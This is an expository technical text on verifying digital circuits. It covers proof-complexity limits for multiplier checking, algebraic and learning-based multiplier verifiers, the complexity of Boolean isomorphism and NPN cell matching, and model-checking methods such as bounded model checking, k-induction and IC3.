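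The proof assumes that the two circuits disagree and takes the lowest output bit k where they do. It then keeps only the columns from k − log₂ n to k, a critical strip of seven columns when n = 64. The columns to the right can affect each circuit's strip only through carries. There are fewer than n of these, each with value 2^k/n, so they add up to less than 2^k. That is too little to cause a disagreement at bit k, so the constraints in the strip are contradictory on their own. The proof goes through the strip row by row, tracking only about 4 log₂ k bits at a time. These bits have about k⁴ combinations, so the whole proof has polynomial size.

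Liew (2026) reports in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* that CDCL solvers fail to find such proofs on standard multipliers, even with substantial guidance. The proofs are also long. For xy = yx, their size is of order n⁶ log n, or about 4 × 10^11 steps for n = 64, before any constant factor.

Liew proves that resolution needs at least 2^(c(n/log n)^(1/4)) steps, for some constant c > 0, to prove associativity, (xy)z = x(yz), for both array and Wallace-tree multipliers. Liew fixes x and z to numbers with few 1s and leaves selected bits of y free. A proof of associativity would then also prove that m + 1 points cannot be paired off with m points along the edges of a graph. Counting the points shows this immediately, but resolution has no short way to count, and earlier work had shown that suitable graphs require exponentially long resolution proofs.

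Better search heuristics therefore cannot prevent a CDCL solver's running time from growing exponentially on this identity. However, the bound is weak at practical sizes. With c = 1 and n = 64, it is below 4 steps. The theorem also doesn't cover Booth multipliers, and it concerns associativity rather than the equivalence of two multipliers. Liew credits the main ideas and the core proof to the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Liew inspected the definitions in that version but warns that they could still contain errors.

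Where short proofs exist, better heuristics can help. A CDCL solver learns so many clauses that it must regularly delete some, and most solvers choose which ones to delete using a score called LBD. Each guess opens a new level in the search, and a clause's LBD is the number of levels on which its variables received their values. In *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on most arithmetic equivalence checks, a clause's LBD nearly always equals its number of terms. LBD then doesn't indicate how useful a clause has been.

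Their replacement gives each new clause a score of 1. The score rises by 1 whenever the clause forces a value or contributes to a conflict, and falls by 1 after every T conflicts. At each clean-up, the solver keeps all clauses with a positive score and deletes the longest 50% to 90% of the rest.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 60 multiplier equivalence problems, 33 from industry and 27 from SAT competitions, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. All 60 pairs were equivalent. With T = 4,096, Kissat solved every problem, taking 1,724 seconds on average, about 40% less than without the change. These averages count each unsolved problem as 20,000 seconds. The older solver MiniSat solved at most 29 problems, nearly twice as many as without the change. They compared values of T on these same 60 problems, so the gain on new multipliers may be smaller.

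### Gates as polynomials

Algebraic verification treats the bits 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers and each gate as a polynomial:

NOT x = 1 − x
x AND y = xy
x OR y = x + y − xy
x XOR y = x + y − 2xy

The specification is a polynomial equal to the number that the output bits represent minus the number they should represent. Li, Li and Xu (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Arisca*. The program starts from the specification and replaces each signal with the polynomial of its gate, working from the outputs back to the inputs. Each signal x is 0 or 1, so the program also replaces x² with x wherever it appears. The circuit is correct exactly when the remainder, the polynomial left after all the replacements, is 0.

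A full adder with inputs a, b and cᵢₙ should satisfy 2c + s = a + b + cᵢₙ, where c is the carry and s the sum bit. A common circuit for it is

t = a XOR b, s = t XOR cᵢₙ
g = a AND b, h = t AND cᵢₙ, c = g OR h

The specification polynomial is 2c + s − a − b − cᵢₙ, and the substitutions go as follows.

| Signal replaced | Polynomial after the step |
|---|---|
| c | 2g + 2h − 2gh + s − a − b − cᵢₙ |
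| s | 2g + 2h − 2gh + t − 2tcᵢₙ − a − b |
| h | 2g − 2gtcᵢₙ + t − a − b |
| g | 2ab − 2abtcᵢₙ + t − a − b |
| t | 0 |

In the last step, abt becomes ab(a + b − 2ab) = ab + ab − 2ab = 0, and the other terms cancel.

For a multiplier of two 2-bit numbers, the specification polynomial is

8o₃ + 4o₂ + 2o₁ + o₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)

The lowest output o₀ is a₀b₀. A half adder, which adds two bits, takes a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ and produces the sum bit o₁ and a carry k. Another half adder takes a₁b₁ and k and produces o₂ and o₃. For every half adder, twice the carry plus the sum bit equals the sum of its inputs, so the program can replace both outputs in one step:

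8o₃ + 4o₂ = 4a₁b₁ + 4k
4k + 2o₁ = 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁

The outputs reduce to 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀, which equals the product (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀), so the remainder is 0.

If a designer mistakenly uses an OR gate instead of XOR for o₂, the remainder is 4a₀a₁b₀b₁. When all four inputs are 1, the remainder equals 4, and the faulty circuit outputs 13 instead of 9 for 3 × 3. Any nonzero remainder gives a counterexample. If we choose a term with the fewest variables and set those variables to 1 and all others to 0, every other term vanishes and the remainder equals that term's coefficient.

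The algebraic method suits arithmetic blocks that engineers can separate from the rest of a design. Beame and Liew point out that on non-arithmetic logic, algebraic tools can handle only problems several orders of magnitude smaller than those SAT solvers can.

### How the polynomials grow

Given enough memory, substitution always ends with the right answer, but the intermediate polynomial may be too large to store. The XOR of n input bits has 2^n − 1 terms as a polynomial, more than a million for 20 bits. A program avoids this expansion when it can replace an adder's carry and sum bits together, as in the 2-bit multiplier. Synthesis often rewrites gates across the boundaries between adders, so the program can no longer find the matching carry and sum bits and has to substitute gate by gate.

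Terms that are always 0, which Li and colleagues call vanishing monomials, are another source of growth. One example is −2gtcᵢₙ in the full adder above, which is 0 because g (a AND b) and t (a XOR b) can never both be 1. The term cancels only after the program has replaced both g and t. If the program first replaces ten other signals in such a term, each by a polynomial with three terms, the term can become 3^10 = 59,049 terms, all of which later cancel. In optimised circuits, many signals feed several gates. A program may follow one path through these gates and leave another for later, so related signals are multiplied together and create more vanishing monomials.

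### Arisca

Li and colleagues built Arisca, an algebraic verifier, to limit this growth. It first searches the and-inverter graph for half adders and full adders. If a signal inside a possible full adder also feeds other logic, Arisca keeps its half adders separate. It uses these half adders to find groups of gates likely to produce vanishing monomials and removes those monomials early.

Arisca also chooses the order of substitution as it goes. It estimates how much each possible substitution would enlarge the polynomial and tries the most promising one. By default, it undoes any substitution that increases the number of terms by more than 1% and tries another. If every available substitution exceeds the limit, it takes the one that leaves the smallest polynomial. Since no single configuration works best for all architectures, Arisca runs several in parallel and stops when one succeeds.

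The test set consisted of 310 unsigned 64-bit multipliers with a range of architectures, in their original form and after optimisation by resyn3 and dc2, two standard procedures in ABC. Each run had 10,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory. The table shows how many circuits Arisca and three earlier algebraic tools verified.

| Tool | Original | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
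| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet | 243 | 23 | 7 |

AMulet's fall from 243 to 7 shows that optimisation can make a circuit much harder to verify without changing its function. Arisca's lead over DynPhaseOrderOpt is small, and it disappears on the dc2 circuits, where both tools' totals fall 28% short of the full set. Part of the lead may come from Arisca running several configurations at once, since the published times count only the fastest. RevSCA reported some correct multipliers as faulty, which Li and colleagues trace to an error in how it extracts adders.

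Arisca also accepts other formulas made of additions and multiplications. It took 35 seconds to verify a signed 127 × 129-bit multiplier with its output cut to 250 bits, and 2.4 seconds to verify a circuit that multiplies a 63-bit number by a 65-bit number and adds a 128-bit number.

### Inferring the architecture

Chen and colleagues' program ReVEAL avoids the growth of the polynomials by returning to equivalence checking with a better reference. It infers the architecture of an optimised multiplier, selects an unoptimised multiplier of the same architecture from a library, and compares the two by SAT solving and sweeping. AMulet has already verified every circuit in the library, which is feasible because these circuits still have their original adders.

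ReVEAL recognises Booth encoding by following the connections from the inputs. For the other two stages it uses a graph neural network, a model that classifies a graph from the features of its nodes and their neighbours. To keep the graphs small, ReVEAL gives the network only the logic behind the eight lowest output bits for the second stage and part of the logic behind the highest bits for the final adder.

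After training on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits, ReVEAL identified the first two stages correctly in every test on wider circuits. Its top prediction for the final adder was correct in 85% of cases, and one of its top three was correct in 98%, so it checks all three in parallel. A wrong prediction can waste time but cannot make a faulty multiplier pass, because the verdict depends on the equivalence check and the verified reference.

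Chen and colleagues tested 64 architectures at 64 and 128 bits, with limits of 3,600 seconds and 8 GB. The table shows how many of the 64 were verified.

| Tool | 64-bit, dc2 | 64-bit, resyn3 | 128-bit, dc2 | 128-bit, resyn3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVEAL | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 52 | 55 | 39 | 45 |
| RevSCA | 26 | 54 | 26 | 44 |
| AMulet | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

ReVEAL took 174 seconds and 75 MB on average, against 936 seconds and 1,374 MB for DynPhaseOrderOpt. But the test circuits came from the same two generator programs as the library, so a reference with the right architecture was always available. A multiplier with an unfamiliar structure could take as long to check as the mismatched pairs did. Chen and colleagues also left out one generator's Booth-encoded designs because their conversion software could not read them. The results don't show whether ReVEAL is stronger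 than Arisca, since the two papers used different circuits and limits.

ReVEAL's equivalence check took 0.05 seconds on average, and at most 2 seconds, to find faults deliberately inserted into 64-bit multipliers. These faults were easy to find, because Chen and colleagues kept only circuits in which random simulation had already exposed an error.

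## Deciding whether two circuits differ only in the names of their inputs

Checking whether two circuits are equivalent requires knowing which input of one corresponds to which input of the other. Sometimes this correspondence is unknown. A file conversion may have lost the signal names, or a synthesis program may be searching for a ready-made component that computes a given function and has to work out which wire goes to which pin.

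### Diagrams, functions and renamings

Two circuits have the same wiring diagram if their gates and connections match one for one when we ignore the names of the inputs. Checking this is a form of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether renaming the vertices of one graph can make it identical to another. Two circuits are equivalent if they compute the same function with the names as given. They are isomorphic if they become equivalent after some permutation of one circuit's inputs. Two circuits are therefore isomorphic if they have the same diagram or are equivalent, but isomorphic circuits may have different diagrams or compute different functions.

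Chip designers often use a looser match, NPN equivalence, which allows negating any of the inputs (N), permuting the inputs (P) and negating the output (N). The table compares four pairs, where A and B are the XOR circuits from the section on equivalence checking.

| Pair | Same diagram | Equivalent | Isomorphic | NPN-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ∧ ¬y and y ∧ ¬x | yes | no | yes | yes |
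| A and B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x ∧ y and x ∨ y | no | no | no | yes |
| x ∧ y and x XOR y | no | no | no | no |

Swapping x and y turns x ∧ ¬y into y ∧ ¬x, so these two circuits differ only in the names of their inputs. No swap turns x ∧ y into x ∨ y, because the first outputs 1 on one input combination and the second on three, and renaming never changes that number. Negating both inputs and the output does turn x ∧ y into x ∨ y, since ¬(¬x ∧ ¬y) equals x ∨ y. Renaming and negation can't turn XOR into either circuit, because XOR outputs 1 on two of the four combinations, and negating inputs or the output keeps that number at two.

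In *The Complexity of Boolean Constraint Isomorphism*, Böhler, Hemaspaandra and colleagues trace the problem to the 19th-century mathematicians Jevons and Clifford, who wanted circuits or formulas for all functions of n variables. There were too many, so they looked for a small set from which simple transformations would produce the rest.

Synthesis programs save work in the same way. A chip manufacturer supplies a library of cells, small circuits with known area and delay, and the program covers the design with them. Permuting a cell's pins requires no extra gates, and inverters add little area and delay, so the program can treat all NPN-equivalent functions as one entry.

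Four inputs can be permuted in 4! = 24 ways and negated in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the output can be negated or left unchanged, which gives 24 × 16 × 2 = 768 transformations.

| Inputs | Functions | Transformations | NPN classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 96 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 768 | 222 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,680 | 616,126 |

Two-input functions fall into four classes: the two constants, the four functions that copy or negate one input, the eight variants of AND, and XOR with its negation. A class of four-input functions has at most 768 members, so there are at least 86 classes. The true number is higher because many transformations leave a symmetric function unchanged. The class of the four-input AND has only 32 members, and that of the four-input parity function has two.

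### Guess a renaming, then check equivalence

Boolean isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether there is a renaming of the inputs such that, for all input values, the two circuits agree. The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because it has this "there is, for all" form. It is also coNP-hard, by the same reduction as equivalence, because a circuit that always outputs 0 still does so after its inputs are renamed.

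Like equivalence, the problem stays coNP-hard for circuits made only of AND and OR gates. Böhler and colleagues, in their study of restricted gate types, start from a formula H that is an OR of three-term ANDs, for which it is coNP-complete to decide whether H is always true. As in their proof for equivalence, they replace each ¬xᵢ by a new input yᵢ. They call the result C and compare

C₁ = (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ)
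C₂ = C₁ ∧ C

If H is always true, then C₂ outputs 1 whenever C₁ does, and the circuits are equivalent. If H fails on some assignment, C₂ outputs 1 on fewer inputs than C₁, and no renaming can make them equivalent. Circuits made only of XOR gates are again easy to compare, because two of them are isomorphic when they compute the parity of the same number of inputs.

The difficulty of deciding isomorphism also depends on how the functions are written down. Cristiano (2026), in *The Complexity Landscape of Boolean Formula Isomorphism*, separates the difficulty of finding a renaming from that of checking equivalence. When the input is a complete truth table, an algorithm can decide isomorphism in time polynomial in the table's length, but that length is 2ⁿ for n inputs. When the input is a list of the assignments on which the function outputs 1, checking equivalence is trivial, but Cristiano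 proves that deciding isomorphism is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism.

One direction of Cristiano's proof turns a graph into a function with one variable per vertex. The function outputs 1 when exactly two variables are 1 and an edge joins their vertices. For a triangle, the list of inputs that give 1 is 110, 101, 011. Renaming the variables is the same as renaming the vertices, so two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their functions differ only in the names of their variables.

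Graph isomorphism is in NP, but nobody has proved it NP-complete or found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. László Babai's algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For circuits and general formulas, an algorithm must search for a renaming and also test whether the two are equivalent under it, and that test is coNP-complete.

### Why the problem is probably not Σ₂ᵖ-complete

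The classes NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Most researchers believe that every level contains problems that the level below it does not. If some level equalled the next, all higher levels would equal it too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy.

Agrawal and Thierauf (1996), in *The Boolean Isomorphism Problem*, proved that isomorphism of formulas is not Σ₂ᵖ-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Their proof, which carries over to circuits, gives a way to convince someone that two formulas are not isomorphic. A renaming of the inputs is short evidence that two circuits are isomorphic, but no similar evidence is known for showing that they are not. Agrawal and Thierauf instead use an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited time and access to random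 bits questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power.

The basic protocol, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had used for graphs, goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks C₁ or C₂ by a coin flip, permutes its inputs at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the circuit it came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

If the circuits are not isomorphic, no renamed version of C₁ computes the same function as a renamed version of C₂, so the prover can always answer correctly by trying all permutations. If the circuits are isomorphic, both produce the same functions with the same probabilities, so the function contains no information about the coin flip. A prover who sees only the function is then right half the time, and passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

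This is enough for graphs, because a randomly renamed graph retains no other trace of its origin. A renamed circuit, however, also retains its structure, including its number of gates. Suppose C₁ is circuit A, with five gates, and C₂ is circuit B, with four. They are equivalent, and therefore isomorphic, but the prover can answer correctly every time by counting gates, so the verifier would accept the false claim that they are not isomorphic.

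The verifier therefore has to send a circuit whose layout depends only on the function. A truth table would hide the layout but has 2ⁿ entries. Agrawal and Thierauf instead use a learning algorithm by Bshouty and colleagues, which assumes an NP oracle, a subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. Without inspecting the gates of the circuit it has to reproduce, the algorithm proposes a circuit and uses the oracle to check whether the two disagree on any input. If they do, it finds the first such input in numerical order by fixing one bit at a time, and uses that input to improve the proposal.

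To keep the number of proposals polynomial, the learner samples circuits that fit all counterexamples so far and proposes their majority vote. Each new counterexample usually eliminates a fixed fraction of the remaining candidates. There are at most exponentially many candidates of a given size, so a polynomial number of proposals suffices.

As Xu (2026) explains in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, the protocol depends on the learner producing the same output for any two equivalent circuits when given the same coin flips. This holds because all the learner's queries are about the function the circuit computes. The learner succeeds with probability at least 2/3 and never outputs a circuit for a different function. When it fails, the verifier rejects. A true claim of non-isomorphism therefore passes with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/2, and repeating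 the protocol widens the gap.

By a general theorem, an interactive proof of this kind can be converted into a single-round proof in which the verifier's coin flips are public. Uwe Schöning had shown that if the complement of a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem had such a proof, with an NP oracle for the verifier, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Non-isomorphism has such a proof, so isomorphism is Σ₂ᵖ-complete only if the hierarchy collapses to that level.

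The theorem doesn't determine the problem's exact complexity, and no one has shown that the problem is in coNP. Agrawal and Thierauf also prove that a program that decides isomorphism could be used to count the matching renamings with only polynomially more work. By contrast, most researchers think that counting the solutions to a SAT formula is much harder than deciding whether one exists.

### When inputs may be merged or fixed

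Synthesis programs can also connect two pins of a cell to the same wire, or tie a pin to a constant. The majority function of x, y and z, which outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1, becomes x ∧ y when z is 0 and x ∨ y when z is 1.

In *Isomorphic Implication*, Bauland and Hemaspaandra describe two subfunction relations between formulas. The first allows variables to be replaced by variables, so several can merge into one. The second also allows variables to be replaced by 0 or 1. The paper cites a theorem by Borchert and Ranjan that deciding either relation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for general formulas. Two formulas are isomorphic if each is a subfunction of the other.

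The interactive proof fails for subfunctions because merging inputs cannot be undone. If a verifier merges all three inputs of either the majority function or x ∧ y ∧ z, the result is x. A prover who receives x therefore cannot tell which function the verifier started with, even though neither is a renaming of the other.

### Formulas built from fixed kinds of constraint

Böhler, Hemaspaandra and colleagues classify the isomorphism problem for formulas that combine constraints from a fixed, finite list of types. A Horn clause is a clause with at most one unnegated variable, and an anti-Horn clause is one with at most one negated variable.

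| Allowed constraints | Example | Isomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| XOR equations with at most two variables | x ≠ y, z = 1 | polynomial time |
| Otherwise, only Horn clauses, only anti-Horn clauses, only clauses with at most two terms, or only XOR equations | x ∨ y | as hard as graph isomorphism |
| Any other list | all three-term clauses | coNP-hard, and at least as hard as graph isomorphism |

A type belongs to a row if it can be rewritten as constraints of that kind. Every list falls into exactly one row.

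The polynomial-time algorithm reduces each formula to a few numbers. Take the constraints

a ≠ b, b ≠ c, d = 1

and compare them with

p = q, q ≠ r, s = 1

In the first set, a and c must be equal, b must be their opposite, and d is fixed at 1. In the second, p and q must be equal, r must be their opposite, and s is fixed at 1. Each set has one fixed variable and one linked group, made up of two equal variables and their opposite. The sizes match, so the sets are isomorphic, for example by renaming a, b, c, d to p, r, q, s.

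The second row comes from graph isomorphism. A graph can be written as a formula with the clause xᵢ ∨ xⱼ for every edge between vertices i and j. Bauland and Hemaspaandra explain that two graphs without isolated vertices are isomorphic exactly when their formulas are.

They also show, as an upper bound for the third row, that a program can solve these problems in polynomial time with one batch of queries to an NP oracle. There are only about 8n³/6 possible three-term clauses on n variables, so the program can query the oracle to find which ones the formula implies. Equivalent formulas imply the same clauses, so this set serves as a standard form. All that remains is to find a renaming between two explicit sets, which is an NP question.

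We can't use this shortcut for circuits by applying the Tseitin translation first, because a renaming then has to match the gate variables too. The clause forms of A and B each have four solutions, one for each combination of x and y. The variable r = x ∨ y is 1 in three of B's solutions, but no variable is 1 in more than two of A's, so the clause forms are not isomorphic even though the circuits are equivalent.

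Another way to limit formulas is to restrict how often each variable appears. *Isomorphism testing of read-once functions and polynomials* gives an algorithm that needs only logarithmic memory when each variable appears at most once. The problem is coNP-hard with three appearances per variable.

### Flipping values instead of renaming

NPN matching allows the inputs and the output to be negated, as well as the inputs to be renamed. Böhler, Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that allowing negated inputs leaves the complexity unchanged. A program can handle a negated output by running the test twice, once with the output negated and once without.

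Xu studies negation on its own, motivated by systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in an image and fixed rules turn those concepts into a decision. Such a system can reach the right decision from the wrong concepts, and symmetries of the rules account for some of these errors. For Boolean rules, a value symmetry is a set of inputs that can all be flipped together without changing the output. The two inputs of XOR are such a set.

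Xu first adapts Agrawal and Thierauf's protocol to two circuits by having the verifier flip a random set of inputs instead of permuting them. The learner hides the layout as before. Therefore, deciding whether flipping some of the inputs turns one circuit's function into the other's is not Σ₂ᵖ-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

The question of whether a single circuit has any value symmetry needs a different proof. To get from two formulas to one, Agrawal and Thierauf mark a variable so that no other variable can take its place. Flips do not move variables, so this marking has no effect on them. Xu instead counts the different functions that flipping inputs can produce. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible sets of flips, including the empty one. If only the empty set leaves the function unchanged, the flips produce 2ⁿ different functions. If there is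 a value symmetry, they produce at most half as many. For example, the AND of two inputs gives four functions, while XOR gives two.

The verifier uses a random hash function to tell these cases apart. It asks the prover for a set of flips that produces a circuit which, once rewritten by the learner, hashes to n + 1 zeros. The prover can find such a set with probability at least 3/8 if there are 2ⁿ different functions and the learner succeeds, but with probability at most 1/4 if there are half as many functions. The verifier runs fifteen hashes in parallel and requires at least five successes, which separates the cases well enough for the general theorems to apply.

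For circuits made only of AND and OR gates, Xu shows that the problem is coNP-complete, because it is equivalent to deciding whether the circuit ignores any of its inputs. Suppose flipping a set of inputs never changes the output. The output is then the same when those inputs are all 0 as when they are all 1. Changing them from 0 to 1 one at a time can never lower the output of such a circuit, so the output stays the same at every step, and the circuit ignores those inputs.

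### How matching programs work

In practice, programs first compute signatures, which are properties that a permitted transformation either preserves or changes in a known way. Suppose a program must implement the function f = p ∧ (q ∨ r), and the library contains the cell g = ¬((a ∧ b) ∨ c). Both functions output 1 on three of the eight input combinations. Negating the output of g would change its count to five, so the program can rule out output negation. It then counts, for each input, how many of the three combinations set that input to 1 and how many set it to 0.

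| Input | Set to 1 | Set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 0 |
| q | 2 | 1 |
| r | 2 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 3 |

Only c can match p, and only with a negation. Inputs q and r must match a and b in either order, also with negations. This leaves two of the 96 transformations, and both work because q and r are interchangeable.

When a program has to look up many functions, it computes a canonical form for each function, which is one chosen representative of the function's class. A common choice is the transformed truth table that is smallest when read as a binary number. Two functions match exactly when their canonical forms are identical, so the program can find a cell with a single table lookup. For four inputs, it can store the answers for all 65,536 functions in advance. For six inputs, each function has 92,160 transformations, and signatures help the program avoid trying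 them all.

The truth table of a circuit with 64 inputs is too large to use, so a program must compute signatures without it. When only renaming is allowed, the program can record which outputs each input can reach, or evaluate the circuit with one input at 1 and all others at 0. If signatures still leave several candidates, the program tentatively pairs two inputs, fixes their values and recomputes the signatures of the rest, backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. Mismatched signatures prove that no match exists, but matching signatures don't prove that one does, so the program finishes with an ordinary equivalence check on the chosen pairing.

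Signatures are less useful for symmetric functions. In the parity of ten inputs, every input has the same counts, 256 and 256, and the output is 1 half the time, so the counts exclude none of the 10! × 2¹⁰ × 2, or about 7.4 billion, transformations. Matching two parity circuits is still easy, because any renaming works. But a program that computes the canonical form by trying every remaining candidate goes through all 7.4 billion and finds only two truth tables.

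Rejecting a near miss can be just as slow. The function

x₁ XOR … XOR x₈ XOR (x₉ ∧ x₁₀)

has exactly the same counts as parity. A different signature separates them at once: the number of input combinations on which flipping a given input changes the output. For parity it is 1,024 for every input, but for x₉ here it is 512, because x₉ has an effect only when x₁₀ is 1.

Programs can also look for interchangeable inputs directly. For parity on ten inputs, testing all 45 pairs of inputs shows that they are all interchangeable, so the program needs to try only one order. Testing pairs of inputs doesn't find every symmetry, however. In (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (a₁₀ ∧ b₁₀), it shows that each aᵢ is interchangeable with its bᵢ, but not that whole pairs can be swapped. Unless the program also tests for swaps of groups, it is left with 10! orders of the pairs, about 3.6 million, all of which give the same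 function.

Some functions have no interchangeable inputs, but all their inputs look alike. In Cristiano's encoding of graphs, a ring of ten vertices and two separate rings of five both give functions of this kind. Each function outputs 1 on ten input combinations, and every input is 1 in two of them. A search that pairs a vertex in one graph with a vertex in the other and follows their neighbours finds the difference after a few steps, when the small ring closes and the large one does not. Other very regular graphs take much more searching. Since a small circuit can encode any graph this way, a matching program that was fast on all such functions would also solve graph isomorphism quickly.

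## Checking circuits with memory

The circuits in the last three sections have no memory. Most chips also contain registers, each of which stores one bit and updates it at every tick of a clock. Between ticks, an ordinary Boolean circuit computes the outputs and the registers' next values from the inputs and the registers' current values.

The values of all the registers form the circuit's state. Since each register holds 0 or 1, n registers allow 2^n states. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from the initial state. An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state. The specifications in this section mostly require that the circuit never reach a bad state. A counterexample is a sequence of inputs, one per tick, that leads to a bad state. The same methods can check software. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), for example, translates C programs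 into circuits with memory.

### Two counters

A 3-bit counter starts at 000 and adds 1 at every tick. Its registers s₂, s₁ and s₀ follow the rules

s₀ becomes ¬s₀
s₁ becomes s₁ XOR s₀
s₂ becomes s₂ XOR (s₁ ∧ s₀)

Let the bad state be 111, which this counter reaches after seven ticks. An n-bit counter of this kind takes 2^n − 1 ticks to reach all ones, which is far too many to simulate when n = 64.

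To see how the methods prove a design safe, we also need a counter that never reaches the bad state. We get one by changing the last rule to "s₂ becomes s₂ ∧ ¬(s₁ ∧ s₀)", because s₂ can then never change from 0 to 1. We call the original the full counter and the altered version the half counter.

| State | Next state, full counter | Next state, half counter |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 001 |
| 001 | 010 | 010 |
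| 010 | 011 | 011 |
| 011 | 100 | 000 |
| 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 101 | 110 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 000 | 000 |

The half counter cycles through the first four states. The other four are possible register values, but no run from 000 reaches them.

### Reachability is PSPACE-complete

A program can decide reachability with little memory. To test whether state t lies within 2^i ticks of state s, it tries every state u as a midpoint. It checks whether u lies within 2^(i−1) ticks of s, then whether t lies within 2^(i−1) ticks of u, and it splits both checks the same way. The shortest run to a state never repeats a state, so it has at most 2^n − 1 ticks, and n levels of splitting are enough. The program stores one n-bit midpoint per level, about n² bits in total, or 4,096 bits for n = 64. But it may try around 2^(n²) combinations of midpoints, so it is impractical.

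The hardness proof starts with any problem in PSPACE and a Turing machine that solves it using m cells of tape. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell at a time. We can build a circuit that carries out one step of the machine per tick, with a few registers for each cell to record its symbol, whether the machine is at that cell and, if so, which internal mode the machine is in. With 3 symbols and 10 modes, a cell has 3 × 11 = 33 possible contents, counting the case where the machine is elsewhere, and these fit into six registers. A cell's next contents depend only on the cell and its two neighbours, so a small group of gates per cell can compute them.

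The circuit starts with the problem instance on the tape, and we call a state bad if the machine has answered yes. The circuit reaches a bad state exactly when the answer is yes, and its size is proportional to m. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Like the counters, this circuit needs no inputs. Such circuits are known as Boolean networks, and *Formula size game and model checking for modal substitution calculus* (2025) calls the PSPACE-completeness of reachability for them folklore.

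### Inductive invariants

A proof of safety usually takes the form of an inductive invariant, a statement that meets three conditions:

1. It is true in the initial state.
2. If it is true in a state, it is true in every possible next state.
3. It is false in every bad state.

For the half counter, "s₂ = 0" meets all three. "The state is not 111" is also an invariant of the half counter, but it is not inductive, because it is true in state 110 and false in the next state, 111.

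Checking the three conditions is a coNP question about a circuit without memory, so a SAT solver can do it. Finding a suitable statement is harder. If every safe circuit had an inductive invariant of polynomial size, safety would be a Σ₂ᵖ question, namely whether some statement of that size meets the three conditions for all states and inputs. PSPACE would then be no larger than Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers doubt, so some safe circuits probably have no inductive invariant of polynomial size.

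### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking takes the least effort to set up. It uses a SAT solver to check whether the circuit can be in a bad state after exactly k ticks, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula contains k copies of the circuit's logic, with the next-state values from each copy feeding the following one, which is called unrolling. The first satisfying assignment gives the inputs for every tick of a shortest counterexample.

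For the 3-bit full counter, the formula is unsatisfiable up to k = 6 and satisfiable at k = 7. A 20-bit counter would need 1,048,575 copies. On the half counter, the method can show only that no bad state appears in the first k ticks, which proves safety once k reaches 2^n − 1. Bounded model checking is therefore mainly a way to find bugs, and it works well on those that appear within a modest number of ticks.

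### k-induction

k-induction adds a second check that can prove safety. The base case is bounded model checking for the first k states of every run. The induction step asks whether k good states in a row can ever lead to a bad one, starting from any state, reachable or not. If neither check finds a violation, the circuit is safe.

On the full counter, the base case finds the bad state at the same depth as bounded model checking. On the 3-bit half counter, the induction step fails for k = 1, 2 and 3 because the run 100, 101, 110, 111 has three good states before the bad one. It succeeds for k = 4 because no state leads to 100. For n bits, the proof needs k = 2^(n−1), which is infeasible for 64 bits even though a very short inductive invariant exists.

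If the half counter had an input that pauses it, it could stay in the unreachable state 110 for any number of ticks before moving to 111, so the induction step would fail for every k. Verifiers can add simple-path constraints, which require all states in the run to be different. The proof then succeeds at k = 4 again, and k-induction eventually settles every circuit because there are only 2^n states. The constraints require comparing every pair of states in the run, which takes 5,050 comparisons for k = 100.

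### IC3

Aaron Bradley introduced IC3, also called property-directed reachability, in 2011. Each of its SAT queries covers a single tick, so it avoids unrolling the circuit. IC3 builds a series of frames F₀, F₁, F₂, …, where Fᵢ is a set of clauses true in every state reachable within i ticks. F₀ describes the initial state exactly, while later frames may also allow unreachable states.

When the last frame Fᵢ still admits a bad state c, IC3 checks whether any state in Fᵢ₋₁ leads to c. If one does, IC3 first tries to exclude that state in the same way, one frame earlier. If this chain of states reaches the initial state, it is a counterexample. If no state leads to c, IC3 adds a clause that excludes c. It then tries to generalise the clause by removing terms, so that it excludes many other states too. After each round, IC3 copies clauses to the next frame if they remain true after another tick.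 When two neighbouring frames become equal, their clauses form an inductive invariant and the circuit is safe.

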